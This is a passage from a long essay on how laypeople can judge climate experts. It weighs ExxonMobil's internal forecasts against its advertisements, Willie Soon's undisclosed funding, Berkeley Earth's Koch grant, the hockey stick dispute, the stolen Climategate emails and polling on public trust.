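|---|---|---|
| Can models forecast warming? | Projections about as precise as those of academics | 1999: forecasts rest on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation |
| How much warmer is a world with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than one with 450? | 1982: about 1.3 °C | 2015: "We do not really know" |
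| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | 1979–1985: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limit any estimate of the human role |

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) classified 187 documents by whether they acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused. The documents included 36 editorial-style advertisements that Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertisements did, while 81 percent expressed doubt. The researchers treated doubt as reasonable if it dated from before the IPCC had reached a conclusion.

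ExxonMobil replied that it had never suppressed its research, and pointed to a list of more than 50 published articles. Supran and Oreskes used that list and agree that the scientists published, but they criticize what the company told everyone else. A better objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so a 1995 Mobil advertisement can't show that Exxon contradicted its own scientists. This objection doesn't apply to the statements in the table, which came from Exxon's chief executive or from the merged company.

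Readers of the *Times* had good reason to discount the advertisements as soon as they appeared, because the company's name on them revealed the conflict of interest. But readers could hardly have known that company scientists disagreed with the advertisements until journalists published internal memos in 2015. A reader who dismissed one of the scientists' papers because an oil company had paid for it would have made a mistake. The most accurate of the 16 projections, with a skill score of 99 percent, came from a chapter that an Exxon scientist coauthored for a US Energy Department volume in 1985.

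### Willie Soon's undisclosed sponsors

Soon studied the sun at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics and argued that it, not carbon dioxide, drives climate change. The Smithsonian employed him part-time but didn't pay for his research, so he raised money for his projects and salary. Greenpeace obtained records of his grants through freedom-of-information requests. Bob Grant of *The Scientist* put the total from fossil-fuel companies at more than $1.2 million over about a decade. Physics Today's *Climate skeptic under investigation for allegedly failing to disclose funding sources* (2015) gives a figure of more than $1.5 million since 2001, but this covers funding from private groups of all kinds.

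The largest known sponsor was Southern Company, an electric utility that burned a great deal of coal. It gave nearly half a million dollars, according to Inside Climate News' *Willie Soon Out of Headlines, but Still in the Crosshairs*. A foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company has large oil interests, gave $230,000.

Inside Climate News' *Smithsonian's Inspector General to Probe Willie Soon* reported that the disclosures of February 2015 concerned 11 studies in nine journals in which Soon had not named these sponsors. Many of the journals required authors to name their sponsors. In progress reports to his funders, Soon had called his completed work "deliverables". His employer, the Smithsonian, shares the blame because it had agreed not to name Southern without the utility's permission and to let the utility see Soon's work before publication.

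Soon responded through the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank (Soon, 2015, *Media Advisory*). He said that money had never motivated him to write a paper, that his industry support had "long been a matter of public record", and that he had followed the usual practice in his field. He offered to disclose more if a journal asked, provided that scientists on all sides did the same. The Smithsonian asked its inspector general to investigate the allegations, reviewed its disclosure rules and stated that it did not support Soon's conclusions about climate.

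He was right that the funding was not a secret. Greenpeace's *Dr Willie Soon* (2011) had disclosed much of it almost four years earlier, and a Reuters story on IOL, a South African news site, reported a total of more than $1 million. A layperson who searched for his name after June 2011 could have found this. But a reader who relied on his papers would have been misled. A *Boston Globe* story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2015) pointed out that Soon and three coauthors had declared no conflicts of interest in a January 2015 paper arguing that the threat of warming was exaggerated. The *Journal of Climate* later amended a 2009 article of his to show that an energy company had funded him.

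Soon's concealment of his funding counts against him more than the funding itself, because it kept readers from deciding how much to discount his work. But it doesn't show whether he was right. Gavin Schmidt (2015), in *The Soon fallacy*, accepted that a company might fund good research that was too radical for the government to fund, so he looked at the argument itself. Soon had found correlations between the sun and Arctic temperatures and concluded that carbon dioxide was not a major cause of climate change. Schmidt compared this to arguing that exercise can't affect people's weight because the calories they eat do. Most laypeople can follow that objection, but they can't easily check his other one, that the correlation almost disappears with newer solar data.

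The money may not have changed Soon's mind. He had put his name to the petition's review by early 1998, several years before energy companies became his main source of funds. The atmospheric scientist Andrew Dessler thinks this is typical. Contrarians "are skeptics first, and the money finds them", he told Inside Climate News for *Willie Soon's Funding Sources and Disclosure Practices Unusual in Climate Research*.

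Sponsors can mislead the public even if every scientist they fund is sincere. Dessler estimates that as many as 2,000 scientists in the United States study global warming. If 3 percent of them reject the consensus, a company has 60 people to choose from. It can pay the most persuasive few to write papers and give talks without asking them to say anything they don't believe. The public would hear from such scientists whether or not the consensus was right, so hearing from them is very weak evidence against it.

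### A Koch foundation helps pay for Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had long criticized government-led climate research. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to recalculate the world's land temperatures and address contrarians' objections. MPR News' *Skeptic finds he now agrees global warming is real* (2011) reported that a quarter of the $600,000 for the research came from Charles Koch's foundation. The foundation was the largest private donor, at $150,000, according to WVU Law's *Berkeley Panel Concludes that Global Warming Is "Real" and That IPCC Estimates* (2011). The Register (2011) listed another $100,000 from Bill Gates.

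Laypeople could find out about the Koch money before the project had any results to judge. Carbon Brief's *The BEST idea reconsidered* (March 1, 2011) cited it as a reason to question the project's neutrality. In the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley scientists' climate data review puts them at center of national debate*, the atmospheric scientist Benjamin Santer asked why a scientist would take money from an organization "with no interest in advancing the science".

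The contrarian blogger Anthony Watts drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Skeptical Science quotes, he said he had more confidence in the project because its funding came without conditions and because of the mix of people involved. He promised to accept its result "even if it proves my premise wrong". That spring, Muller testified to a House committee, and the project's early findings supported the existing record. Watts and other contrarian bloggers then attacked the project, according to Carbon Brief.

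The full results came out in October 2011. Muller's team had used more than 36,000 weather stations, compared with about 7,000 in the main existing records. They tested whether badly placed stations, growing cities, adjustments to the data or the choice of stations had exaggerated the warming on land, and found that none had. In July 2012 Muller wrote that "humans are almost entirely the cause" of the warming, in an article quoted in Legal Planet's *Muller Serves Up a Koch Zero, No Ice* (2012). Berkeley Earth is more cautious on its website, where it says that greenhouse gas emissions are the best explanation for the warming but that its analysis doesn't prove they caused it.

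Someone who had rejected the project because of its funding would have rejected a correct result. Santer's suspicion was still reasonable in March 2011. If Muller had announced that the warming was an illusion, the Koch money would have been a reason to wait for other scientists to check his result. Once he announced that the warming was real, the money became a reason to believe him, as in the example of the sponsored scientist.

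Berkeley Earth also did poorly on several of Anderson's other criteria. Muller had published on ancient climates, but his project's lead scientist was another physicist. The team talked to the press before journals had accepted its papers. It then published several of them in a new, little-known journal because of its open access and quick decisions. Robinson had given a similar reason for sending his review to a doctors' journal. A layperson comparing Muller's project with Robinson's review would have done better to notice that Muller's team put its data and programs online, listed its donors, and reported findings that disappointed one of them.

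### Do grants bias mainstream scientists too?

Contrarians reply that climate scientists also have interests. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero made a general version of this point in 2017, and Levy applies it to climate. Many scientists depend on grants for part or all of their salaries, and they also want prestige. Levy points to the replication crisis, in which researchers couldn't reproduce many published findings. He thinks it arose largely because scientists chose methods that helped them publish over methods that helped them find the truth. He claims that a novice who isn't already sure whom to trust can't tell which side's interests distort its judgment more, though he doesn't himself believe that climate scientists are as compromised as the paid merchants of doubt.

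Reporters at Inside Climate News took up Soon's challenge to examine the other side. They found no mainstream climate scientist who had hidden a funder or let one review results in advance. The nearest case was Kerry Emanuel of MIT, who had not disclosed in a 2012 paper that he sat on the boards of two insurance companies. After a complaint on a contrarian blog, the journal added the information. Gavin Schmidt told the reporters that over 95 percent of the money for conventional climate research came from federal agencies, which publish their grants.

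The reporters mostly interviewed mainstream scientists and critics of contrarians, so they may have missed cases. Their finding that mainstream funding is easier to look up also answers only part of the objection, because a scientist can still depend on a publicly disclosed grant. If agencies rewarded alarming results, full disclosure wouldn't remove the bias.

Laypeople can ask whether people with opposite interests reached the same answer, instead of weighing one side's temptations against the other's. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast almost exactly as much warming as government-funded scientists did. They should have forecast less if government money had produced the government-funded forecasts. Muller's team, which had money from a foundation whose founder also paid for contrarian groups, found the same warming as the government agencies. American presidents who opposed climate treaties,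 such as George W. Bush, ran the agencies that awarded most of the grants, yet scientists with those grants kept reporting that humans were warming the planet.

This is good evidence that funding doesn't explain the consensus. It doesn't rule out a mistake that everyone shared, because Exxon's scientists worked with academics and used similar models. A novice also has to trust the people who scored the forecasts, and they have interests of their own. Supran and colleagues had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports environmental causes. Two of the three had advised on lawsuits against oil companies, and both supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. They disclosed this work in the paper and used a scoring method that other researchers had designed for academic forecasts. ExxonMobil has the original documents and plenty of people who could repeat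 the calculation, and it would gain a lot by finding an error.

These cases also help test the familiar reply that any scientist who overturned the consensus would be famous. Levy answered that social and financial pressure might stop anyone from gathering the evidence. But oil companies were outside academic pressure and could pay for years of research. Refuting human-caused warming would have been worth far more to them than a prize is to a professor. Yet Exxon's own scientists and models confirmed the mainstream view. This evidence is more convincing than the appeal to fame because it doesn't depend on anyone defying their colleagues or employer.

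Muller's experience supports both sides. He raised $600,000 and assembled about a dozen scientists to test the temperature record, so it was possible to challenge part of the consensus. However, his group, Berkeley Earth, says that one journal refused to send its main results to reviewers until a separate paper on its unfamiliar statistical methods had appeared. The team thought the delay would almost certainly have kept its work out of the next IPCC report. A dissenter with new methods could expect the same obstacles, although the journal wasn't punishing dissent in this case, since the team's results agreed with the mainstream. Testing land temperatures is also a much smaller job than replacing the theory of greenhouse warming.

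### Money that nobody can trace

ExxonMobil signed its advertisements, and Soon worked for an institution that had to answer requests for records, but much of the money behind organized doubt campaigns is harder to trace. In a 2013 paper, the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 118 organizations in what he calls the climate change counter-movement, the think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that oppose action on climate change. He found tax data for 91 of them, which had a combined income of about $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. More than 75 percent of their funding had no identifiable source.

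Brulle and his colleagues later extended the study. The Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021) reports that the groups' income rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018 and averaged $616 million a year. Unidentified sources provided 74 percent of the income.

These totals cover the groups' income for all purposes, though people often quote them as the amount spent on climate denial. The US Chamber of Commerce, one of the 91, also lobbies on taxes, trade and much else. Nobody knows how much the groups spent on climate, or how little of that went to research, and Brulle called the question "a black box". According to the Inside Philanthropy article *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, *Obstructing action* also contains a much lower estimate of about $36 million a year in funding for the counter-movement. The totals leave out money that never passed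 through such groups, including ExxonMobil's advertising budget and the grants that Soon's sponsors paid to the Smithsonian.

The share without a known source matters more to a layperson than the total. If someone looks up a think tank and finds no oil money, there may be none, or the donors may have hidden it. Donors Trust, one of Soon's sponsors, exists partly to hide where money comes from. Donors give to the trust, which passes the money on under its own name. In 2016 the Smithsonian began requiring its researchers to name the source of any large grant when they published. Within days, Soon had a new grant from Donors Trust, according to a report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Naming the trust would satisfy the rule without telling readers whose money it was.

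Other contrarians have no financial motive. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the early campaigns and found that a few physicists had disputed the evidence on one subject after another, including acid rain, the ozone hole, secondhand smoke and global warming. Some had industry ties, among them Seitz, who had helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds give away research money. Brulle also says in *Smithsonian Magazine* that some people and organizations worked on both tobacco and climate.

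But Oreskes and Conway don't think money was the main motive. The physicists had built their careers on Cold War weapons and defense research, and they saw environmental regulation as a step toward socialism. They would probably have opposed it without being paid. Such a commitment can distort judgment as much as a salary can, and it doesn't appear in tax records. Laypeople could look for it in a person's political statements, but many climate scientists have political views too, and Levy's objection is much harder to answer for political views than for money.

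Robinson says private individuals paid for the Oregon Petition and industry gave nothing. If so, a layperson who checked only for conflicts of interest would have found nothing wrong with it, although hardly any of its signers were climate scientists.

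## The hockey stick graph and the 2009 stolen emails

Contrarians say that mainstream climate scientists themselves fail the tests of honesty and responsibility. Their two best-known accusations concern a graph of past temperatures that looks like a hockey stick and about 1,000 emails that someone stole from a British university in 2009. Both accusations were partly true, so these cases are harder to judge by Anderson's criteria than the Oregon Petition was.

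### A thousand years of temperatures

Thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In a 1998 paper, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined proxies from many places to estimate Northern Hemisphere temperatures over 600 years, and in a 1999 paper they extended the estimate to 1,000 years. They worked out how the proxies had varied with measured temperatures between 1902 and 1980, tested this relationship on older thermometer readings, and applied it to the centuries before thermometer records.

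Their curve declines slowly for about 900 years, like the shaft of a hockey stick, and rises sharply in the 20th century, like the blade. They concluded that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. The IPCC displayed the graph prominently in its 2001 report.

Two Canadians challenged it. Stephen McIntyre had a mathematics degree and had spent his career in the mining business, and Ross McKitrick was an economist. On Anderson's expertise ranking, McIntyre was at level two and McKitrick at level three, or four if his statistical training counts. Their main criticism was about principal component analysis, a method that condenses many series of data into a few composites. It gives the most weight to the series that depart furthest from a baseline. Statisticians normally use each series' average over its whole length as the baseline, but Mann's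 team used the average for the 20th-century calibration period. This matters because, for any baseline b,

average of (x − b)² = variance of x + (mean of x − b)²

Suppose two tree-ring series each have a variance of 1. In the first, the 20th-century average equals the long-term average, so its score is 1. In the second, the two averages differ by 1.5, so its score is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The method treats the second series as more than three times as variable as the first simply because its 20th century was unusual. It therefore gives more weight to series that already look like hockey sticks.

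### The Academy's verdict

According to PBS's *Earth Warmest in 400 Years, Panel of Scientists Says* (2006), the chairman of the House Science Committee requested a study after another House committee started investigating the graph's three authors. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, appointed a committee of scientists and statisticians.

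The National Academy of Sciences committee agreed with McIntyre and McKitrick about the method. Its members generated 50 random series with no common signal, used the last 100 of 600 values as the baseline, and got a leading principal component with a spurious trend. They advised against the method but found that it had made little difference to the graph, since researchers who didn't use principal components got similar curves. The committee took two other criticisms more seriously. Before the 16th century, the graph depended strongly on trees from one region of the western United States, and published reconstructions in general had understated their uncertainty.

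The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) expressed high confidence that the last few decades of the 20th century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. The committee called the same claim only "plausible" for the whole millennium, and it had even less confidence in the claims about the 1990s and 1998. It also noted that such reconstructions are not the primary evidence that humans are warming the planet. The evidence that greenhouse gases trap heat would be the same even if the Middle Ages had been warmer than the graph shows.

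A second investigation was less careful. Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the statistician Edward Wegman to examine the graph. Wegman's 2006 report also found the method faulty. When others replied that correcting the method hardly changed the result, he told Congress, "Method Wrong + Answer Correct = Bad Science." He had a point about the method, but a citizen trying to learn about the climate needed to know whether the answer was correct, and Wegman hadn't tried to find out.

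Wegman also argued that the field was too close-knit for independent peer review, since at least 43 researchers had written papers with Mann. Critics later found that his team had copied passages without proper credit, including some from a textbook by Bradley, one of the scientists under investigation. In 2011 a journal retracted for plagiarism an article based on the report's analysis of coauthors. Wegman's university reprimanded him over the article, though it found no misconduct in the report to Congress. A blogger found that the report's sample of hockey sticks made from random noise came from the 100 most hockey-stick-shaped results of 10,000 simulations.

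Anderson's list of signs of dishonesty includes plagiarism and misleading statistics. Someone who dismissed the Wegman report for these reasons would also have dismissed its correct claim about the baseline, which the Academy's committee had confirmed. Signs of dishonesty are a reason not to take a person's word, but they can't show which claims are false.

### Later reconstructions

Mann and several colleagues followed the committee's suggestions in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), a new reconstruction that used far more proxies and different statistical methods. It found that recent warmth was unusual compared with at least the previous 1,300 years, whether or not tree-ring data were included. McIntyre and McKitrick objected in the same journal that the team had used some Finnish lake sediment data upside down, so that warmth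 counted as cold. Mann's team replied that its methods worked whichever way up the data were. A layperson could see that each side was answering the other, but could not tell who was right.

Better evidence came in 2019 from PAGES 2k, an international group of researchers that did not include Mann. The group applied seven statistical methods to one large collection of proxies. With every method, the fastest warming over periods of 20 years or more came in the second half of the 20th century. This answers the complaint that the graph's shape depends on the statistics, but not that it depends on the choice of proxies, because all seven methods used the same ones.

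The Academy's committee had warned that reconstructions often share data and so are not completely independent. Glaciers provide a more independent check, because scientists can use physics, rather than calibration against thermometers, to estimate how much warming would shorten a glacier. These estimates show about 0.6 °C of warming between 1850 and 1990, consistent with thermometer records, but they reach back only to about 1600.

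### Who corrected errors, and who repeated them?

This dispute is Anderson's main example of scientists correcting errors while contrarians repeat refuted claims, which is dialogic irrationality that a layperson can recognize. She writes that contrarians kept alleging fraud "as if nothing has happened since", and cites the Senate minority report as an archive whose compilers add accusations but never remove the refuted ones.

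But her summary makes the scientists look more responsive than they were. She writes that after the Academy found errors, one of the authors corrected them and published new work, but the paper she cites for this appeared in 2004, two years before the Academy's study. She also cites the Academy's study twice, first through a news story as the investigation and then directly as corroboration by other scientists. The study reviews other teams' reconstructions, but a reader could easily think the two citations refer to different sources. "Plausible" is also weaker than her statement that the Academy confirmed the substance of the results. The 2008 reconstruction would have been a better example of scientists responding to criticism.

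Anderson also claims that contrarians "don't publish their criticisms in peer-reviewed scientific journals". This is fair to most of the people who called the graph a fraud, but wrong about McIntyre and McKitrick, who found the flaw. The only paper of theirs she cites appeared in *Energy & Environment*, whose editor openly sympathized with contrarians. But in 2005 they published their statistical criticism in *Geophysical Research Letters*, a respected journal, and then replied there to other researchers' comments. McIntyre later coauthored a paper in the *Journal of Climate* that criticized an estimate of Antarctic warming by Eric Steig and others.

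The critics were also more open than the scientists in 2005. McIntyre and McKitrick had posted their computer code, while Mann told the *Wall Street Journal* that handing over his would mean giving in to intimidation. He released it later that year, after Barton demanded it. A citizen who judged the two sides on openness alone would have preferred the critics. That citizen would have been right about the statistics, but wrong to conclude that the recent warming was nothing unusual.

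### What the stolen emails said

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone copied more than 1,000 emails from a server at the University of East Anglia and put them online. They came from the Climatic Research Unit, a small group that maintained one of the main records of global temperature. An anonymous message called them a "random selection", but outsiders could not check how the thief had chosen them. People were also comparing what scientists said in private with what their critics said in public. The public had no similar set of contrarians' emails until 2026, when a court ordered the release of some connected with a US Energy Department report.

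The university asked Muir Russell, a former head of the University of Glasgow, to investigate the scientists' conduct. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, but criticized them and the university for repeatedly failing to be open. Most of the controversy was about messages from the unit's director, Phil Jones:

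| What Jones wrote | What he was writing about | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| He had used a "trick" to "hide the decline" (1999) | Replacing tree-ring data with measured temperatures on a graph | The graph was misleading because it didn't explain the replacement |
| He would keep two papers out of an IPCC report, even if he had to "redefine" the peer-reviewed literature (2004) | Papers disputing the temperature record | The scientists did not misuse the IPCC process |
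| He asked Mann to delete emails (2008) | Correspondence about an IPCC report, after a freedom-of-information request | Someone may have deleted emails to avoid releasing them |

The decline in Jones's message was in the density of wood in certain northern trees, which stopped following temperature around 1960. Many people thought he was hiding a decline in temperature. Laypeople could have ruled this out from the date, because he wrote the message in 1999 and the hottest year then on record was 1998. Skeptical Science's *Climategate* quotes Jones's explanation that by "trick" he meant a mathematical approach to a problem.

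That explanation addresses the word but not the graph. If those trees didn't register recent warmth, they might not have registered medieval warmth either, so readers needed to see the decline. Russell's team noted that scientists had discussed it openly in journals, but the graph was for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, whose readers were unlikely to know those articles. Gavin Schmidt and Michael Mann replied on RealClimate that hardly anyone had noticed this cover before the theft. They were probably right, so the graph can't have misled many people, but it still belongs under misleading statements on Anderson's list.

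Despite the boast about the two papers, the IPCC report cited both. Jones was one of a large group of authors and couldn't decide the wording alone. In an equally famous email, the American climate scientist Kevin Trenberth called it a "travesty" that scientists couldn't account for a recent lack of warming. He was complaining about gaps in the measurements of where heat goes in the climate system, and had made the same complaint in a journal article that year.

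### How much withholding data counts

Anderson treats refusing to share data "for no good reason" as a way of evading peer review. In 2005 Jones refused a request for weather-station data from Warwick Hughes, an Australian critic, and asked why he should share the data when Hughes's aim was "to try and find something wrong with it". This is a bad reason, because other inquirers are supposed to look for mistakes.

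Jones had some better reasons. National weather services had supplied part of the data on condition that the unit didn't pass it on. Critics also organized a campaign in July 2009 that sent the university about 60 information requests within a few days, but that can't excuse refusals from years earlier. *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, found that Jones had followed common practice in climate science. That makes him less blameworthy, but it also means a layperson would have to hold the same thing against many of his colleagues. The Academy's committee had already called in 2006 for full access to published data.

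Jones's attempt to have emails deleted is the most serious mark against him. The deputy information commissioner indicated that the university might have broken the law but that it was too late to prosecute. The House committee called it unsatisfactory to leave the matter unresolved. Russell later told members of Parliament that his team hadn't asked Jones directly whether he had deleted emails.

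All this is good evidence that Jones and his university were not properly accountable to their critics. How much this counts against the temperature record depends on whether others could check the record without them. Russell's team downloaded station data from public sources, wrote its own program in less than two days and got similar results. According to the university, over 95 percent of the unit's station data had been available elsewhere for years. In 2011, after an order from the information commissioner, the university released the rest, except for data from 19 Polish stations. No critic has since used the data to show that the unit invented the warming. Berkeley Earth found the same warming.

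Anderson's advice to accept a consensus despite a few cases of dishonesty works here because several groups had measured the warming separately. The advice would be much more dangerous if every group had depended on data that only Jones could see.

Critics didn't accept the inquiries as independent. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, called them hurried and objected to the choice of panel members and to letting the unit suggest which of its papers a panel under Lord Oxburgh should read. The foundation opposes much climate policy, and its director, Benny Peiser, had failed to refute Oreskes's count of papers. But some of these objections are reasonable, since the university had commissioned two of the inquiries into its own staff. Still, Oxburgh's panel said the unit would benefit from working more closely with statisticians, according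 to the World Resources Institute's *Summarizing the Investigations on Climate Science* (2010). McIntyre had been saying roughly the same about the field.

Some people who accepted the consensus also criticized the scientists. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020) mentions the environmentalist George Monbiot and the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Monbiot had called for Jones to resign, but after Russell's report he decided in *Filth and Fury* (Monbiot, 2010) that Jones should stay, "but only just".

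### Did journals suppress dissent?

Anderson doubted that journals suppressed sound dissent, because nobody had published a collection of unfairly rejected papers. The strength of this argument depends on how likely researchers whose work was suppressed would be to publish a convincing collection. If the chance was 90 percent, the absence of one would cut the odds of suppression to a tenth of what they were, but if it was 50 percent, the odds would fall only by half.

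The emails are a reason to choose a lower number. In 2004 Jones told Mann that he had recently rejected two papers by people who said his unit was wrong about Siberia, and that he "went to town" in both reviews. One seems to have been by Lars Kamel, a Swedish researcher. Monbiot thought the rejection might have been unfair and criticized Russell's team for not investigating it. Kamel didn't publish the paper elsewhere to show that the rejection was biased. Referees are usually anonymous, so authors may never learn that someone they had criticized rejected their work.

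However, one doubtful case doesn't show that a large body of research was suppressed. Jones was an obvious person to review a paper about his own data, and a harsh review may be correct. Russell's team examined three other accusations in detail and found no evidence that the scientists had subverted peer review. A second release in 2011 gave contrarians thousands more emails to search, but they still didn't produce the collection Anderson described. Some have instead circulated lists of hundreds of peer-reviewed papers that supposedly support them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that journals won't print such papers.

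One of those three accusations concerned a published paper. In 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published an article by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas arguing that the 20th century was probably not unusually warm. Jones and Mann discussed boycotting the journal, which looks like an attempt to punish an editor for publishing dissent. But half of the journal's ten editors then resigned over its handling of the paper, and its publisher admitted that the evidence didn't convincingly support the main claims. One of those editors, Hans von Storch, published a criticism of the hockey stick the following year, so he is unlikely to have resigned to protect Mann.

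Peer review therefore stopped neither the faulty method in Mann's graph nor the faulty conclusions in Soon's article. Experiments suggest that such failures are common. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who found fewer than three on average. Journals can also easily claim to be peer-reviewed without reviewing papers carefully. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of a fake, obviously flawed cancer study to 304 open-access journals, and 157 had accepted it.

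Russell and colleagues likewise warned against treating peer review as a guarantee that a particular paper is right. Peer review is more useful for judging a person's conduct over time. Publishing in a journal lets other specialists find mistakes, as McIntyre and McKitrick did in Mann's work and other climate scientists did in Soon's. A citizen learns little from knowing that a paper passed peer review, and more from what happened to it in the following years.

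### A blind test of contrarian claims

If contrarians suspect that climate scientists and their reviewers are biased, one solution is to ask experts who don't know the data are about the climate. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues did this in *A blind expert test of contrarian claims about climate data* (2016). They collected typical contrarian statements, such as the claim that Arctic ice is recovering, and rewrote them as statements about economic or population figures. They then showed the data and the rewritten statements to economists and statisticians, who judged the contrarian interpretations misleading and the mainstream interpretations of the same data accurate and relevant to policy.

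The economists and statisticians had no climate careers to protect and no reason to favor either side, so groupthink among climate scientists can't explain their answers. The result also helps laypeople, because they can understand the design without analyzing the data. But the researchers, who strongly support the consensus, chose the statements. The test also covered only patterns in the data, such as whether a trend has stopped, and not what causes the warming. Hiding the subject kept the economists and statisticians from using physical knowledge that might affect the interpretation.

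McIntyre's criticism of the hockey stick would probably have passed a test like this. The Academy's committee confirmed the statistical flaw using random numbers instead of climate data.

### Can openness reduce trust?

The parliamentary committee thought the university would have avoided many of its problems if the unit had published its data and methods. The philosopher Stephen John, by contrast, argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or honest with the public, and that demanding these virtues is dangerous.

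According to John, laypeople accept a scientific claim because they think scientific institutions only let through claims that meet high standards, and that such claims deserve belief. They judge whether the institutions are working by comparing what they see with their own picture of how good science is done. If that picture is false, seeing more can mislead them. Someone who imagines that scientists are always disinterested and polite will be shocked by emails in which they insult critics and discuss how to present a graph, even if this is normal in fields that produce reliable knowledge, and will lose trust in claims that deserve it. A post on a statistics blog, *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn* (2018), quotes John's comparison with sausage factories, whose sales may not benefit from publicity about what goes on inside.

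John proposes that scientists avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means letting what they want to be true influence what they assert.

His argument is a problem for Anderson because her criteria assume that more information about scientists' conduct leads laypeople to better judgments. The argument explains the reaction to the word "trick" well but is less convincing about the refusal to share data, because giving data to a critic who can analyze them is different from showing the public how scientists talk to each other. Critics need the data to find errors, and laypeople benefit from the critics' work even if they never look at the data.

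Secrecy can also fail. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, recalls a 1961 survey in which 90 percent of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Many doctors meant well, but a patient who knows about such a policy can no longer be reassured by a doctor's good news. Similarly, if people learn that scientists conceal untidy work to protect the public's trust, they have a reason to discount everything those scientists say. According to *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann thinks objections like John's are reasons to qualify transparency rather than abandon it.

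Opponents can misuse demands for openness. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule against relying on studies whose data were not public. The rule would have excluded important air pollution research based on confidential medical records. *Dark Transparency*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the strategy as deregulation disguised as a defense of scientific values.

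In 2016, Lewandowsky and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop proposed a list of "red flags" to help distinguish harassment from legitimate criticism. *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science* (Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich, 2016) reports that the proposal caused some consternation among science bloggers. Such a list would be useful for dealing with floods of requests. But deciding who gets data by judging their motives, as Jones did with Hughes, is risky because a hostile critic can find a real mistake, as McIntyre did.

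### The effect on public opinion

The emails reduced trust among some people who heard about them. In a 2013 paper, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared national surveys of Americans from late 2008 and from the weeks after the theft. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83 to 74 percent. Only 29 percent had heard of the emails, but about half of those said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists. The loss of trust was mostly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views.

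The emails can't have caused the whole decline. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question and also found a fall from 71 to 57 percent, but its second survey was in early October 2009, more than a month before the theft. Between its two surveys, the economy collapsed and climate policy became more partisan. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and those who already doubted global warming may have named the emails as a reason afterward. Google searches about the affair faded within weeks.

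So the emails probably confirmed the doubts of people already inclined to distrust climate scientists more than they created new doubters. The inquiries received much less attention than the accusations had. They were also harder to understand, because anyone could repeat "hide the decline", but readers needed a paragraph about tree rings to see what was and wasn't wrong with the graph.

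## Experiments on how the public judges climate experts

The stolen emails affected people differently depending on their values, although everyone could read the same messages and inquiries. Anderson explains such differences by distinguishing people's capacity to judge experts reliably with the information available to them from their disposition, or inclination, to do so. She had used her web search to argue that Americans had the capacity, but she thought many lacked the disposition.

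### Public opinion in 2010 and since

She cited polls showing that public opinion had moved away from the science. In 2010 Gallup found that 50 percent of Americans believed human activity had caused global warming, down from 61 percent in 2007. The share who thought most scientists believed that warming was occurring fell from 65 percent in 2006 to 50 percent in 2010. Over the same four years, the share who thought claims about its seriousness were exaggerated rose from 30 to 48 percent.

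Opinion later recovered. In national surveys that Yale and George Mason universities ran in 2024 and 2025, about 70 percent of Americans said global warming was happening, and about 60 percent said humans were mostly causing it. But only a little over half thought that most scientists believed warming was happening, and roughly one in five put agreement among climate scientists above 90 percent. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024), a guide to communicating the consensus, cites older figures, in which people's average guess at the level of agreement was 67 percent and only 13 percent of Americans knew it was over 90. It adds that many science teachers don't know this either, and so present contrarian views alongside mainstream science.

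The national figures don't show the large difference between the parties. In 1998, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed global warming was happening. By 2018, 89 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans thought humans were causing it, according to Gallup figures cited in *Believing to belong* by the philosopher Helen De Cruz (2020).

Polls can't show whether people lack the capacity or the disposition. Someone who puts the consensus at 67 percent may be unable to find the real figure, or may never have looked. Paying people for correct answers can help separate the two, because money can make them try harder but can't give them knowledge they lack. De Cruz cites an experiment that did this with questions about the economy under past presidents. Democrats and Republicans disagreed less when they were paid for correct answers, so some of them must have suspected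 that their party's answer was wrong. This supports Anderson's distinction, but the questions weren't about climate, and no one had to choose between experts.

### Identical credentials, opposite judgments

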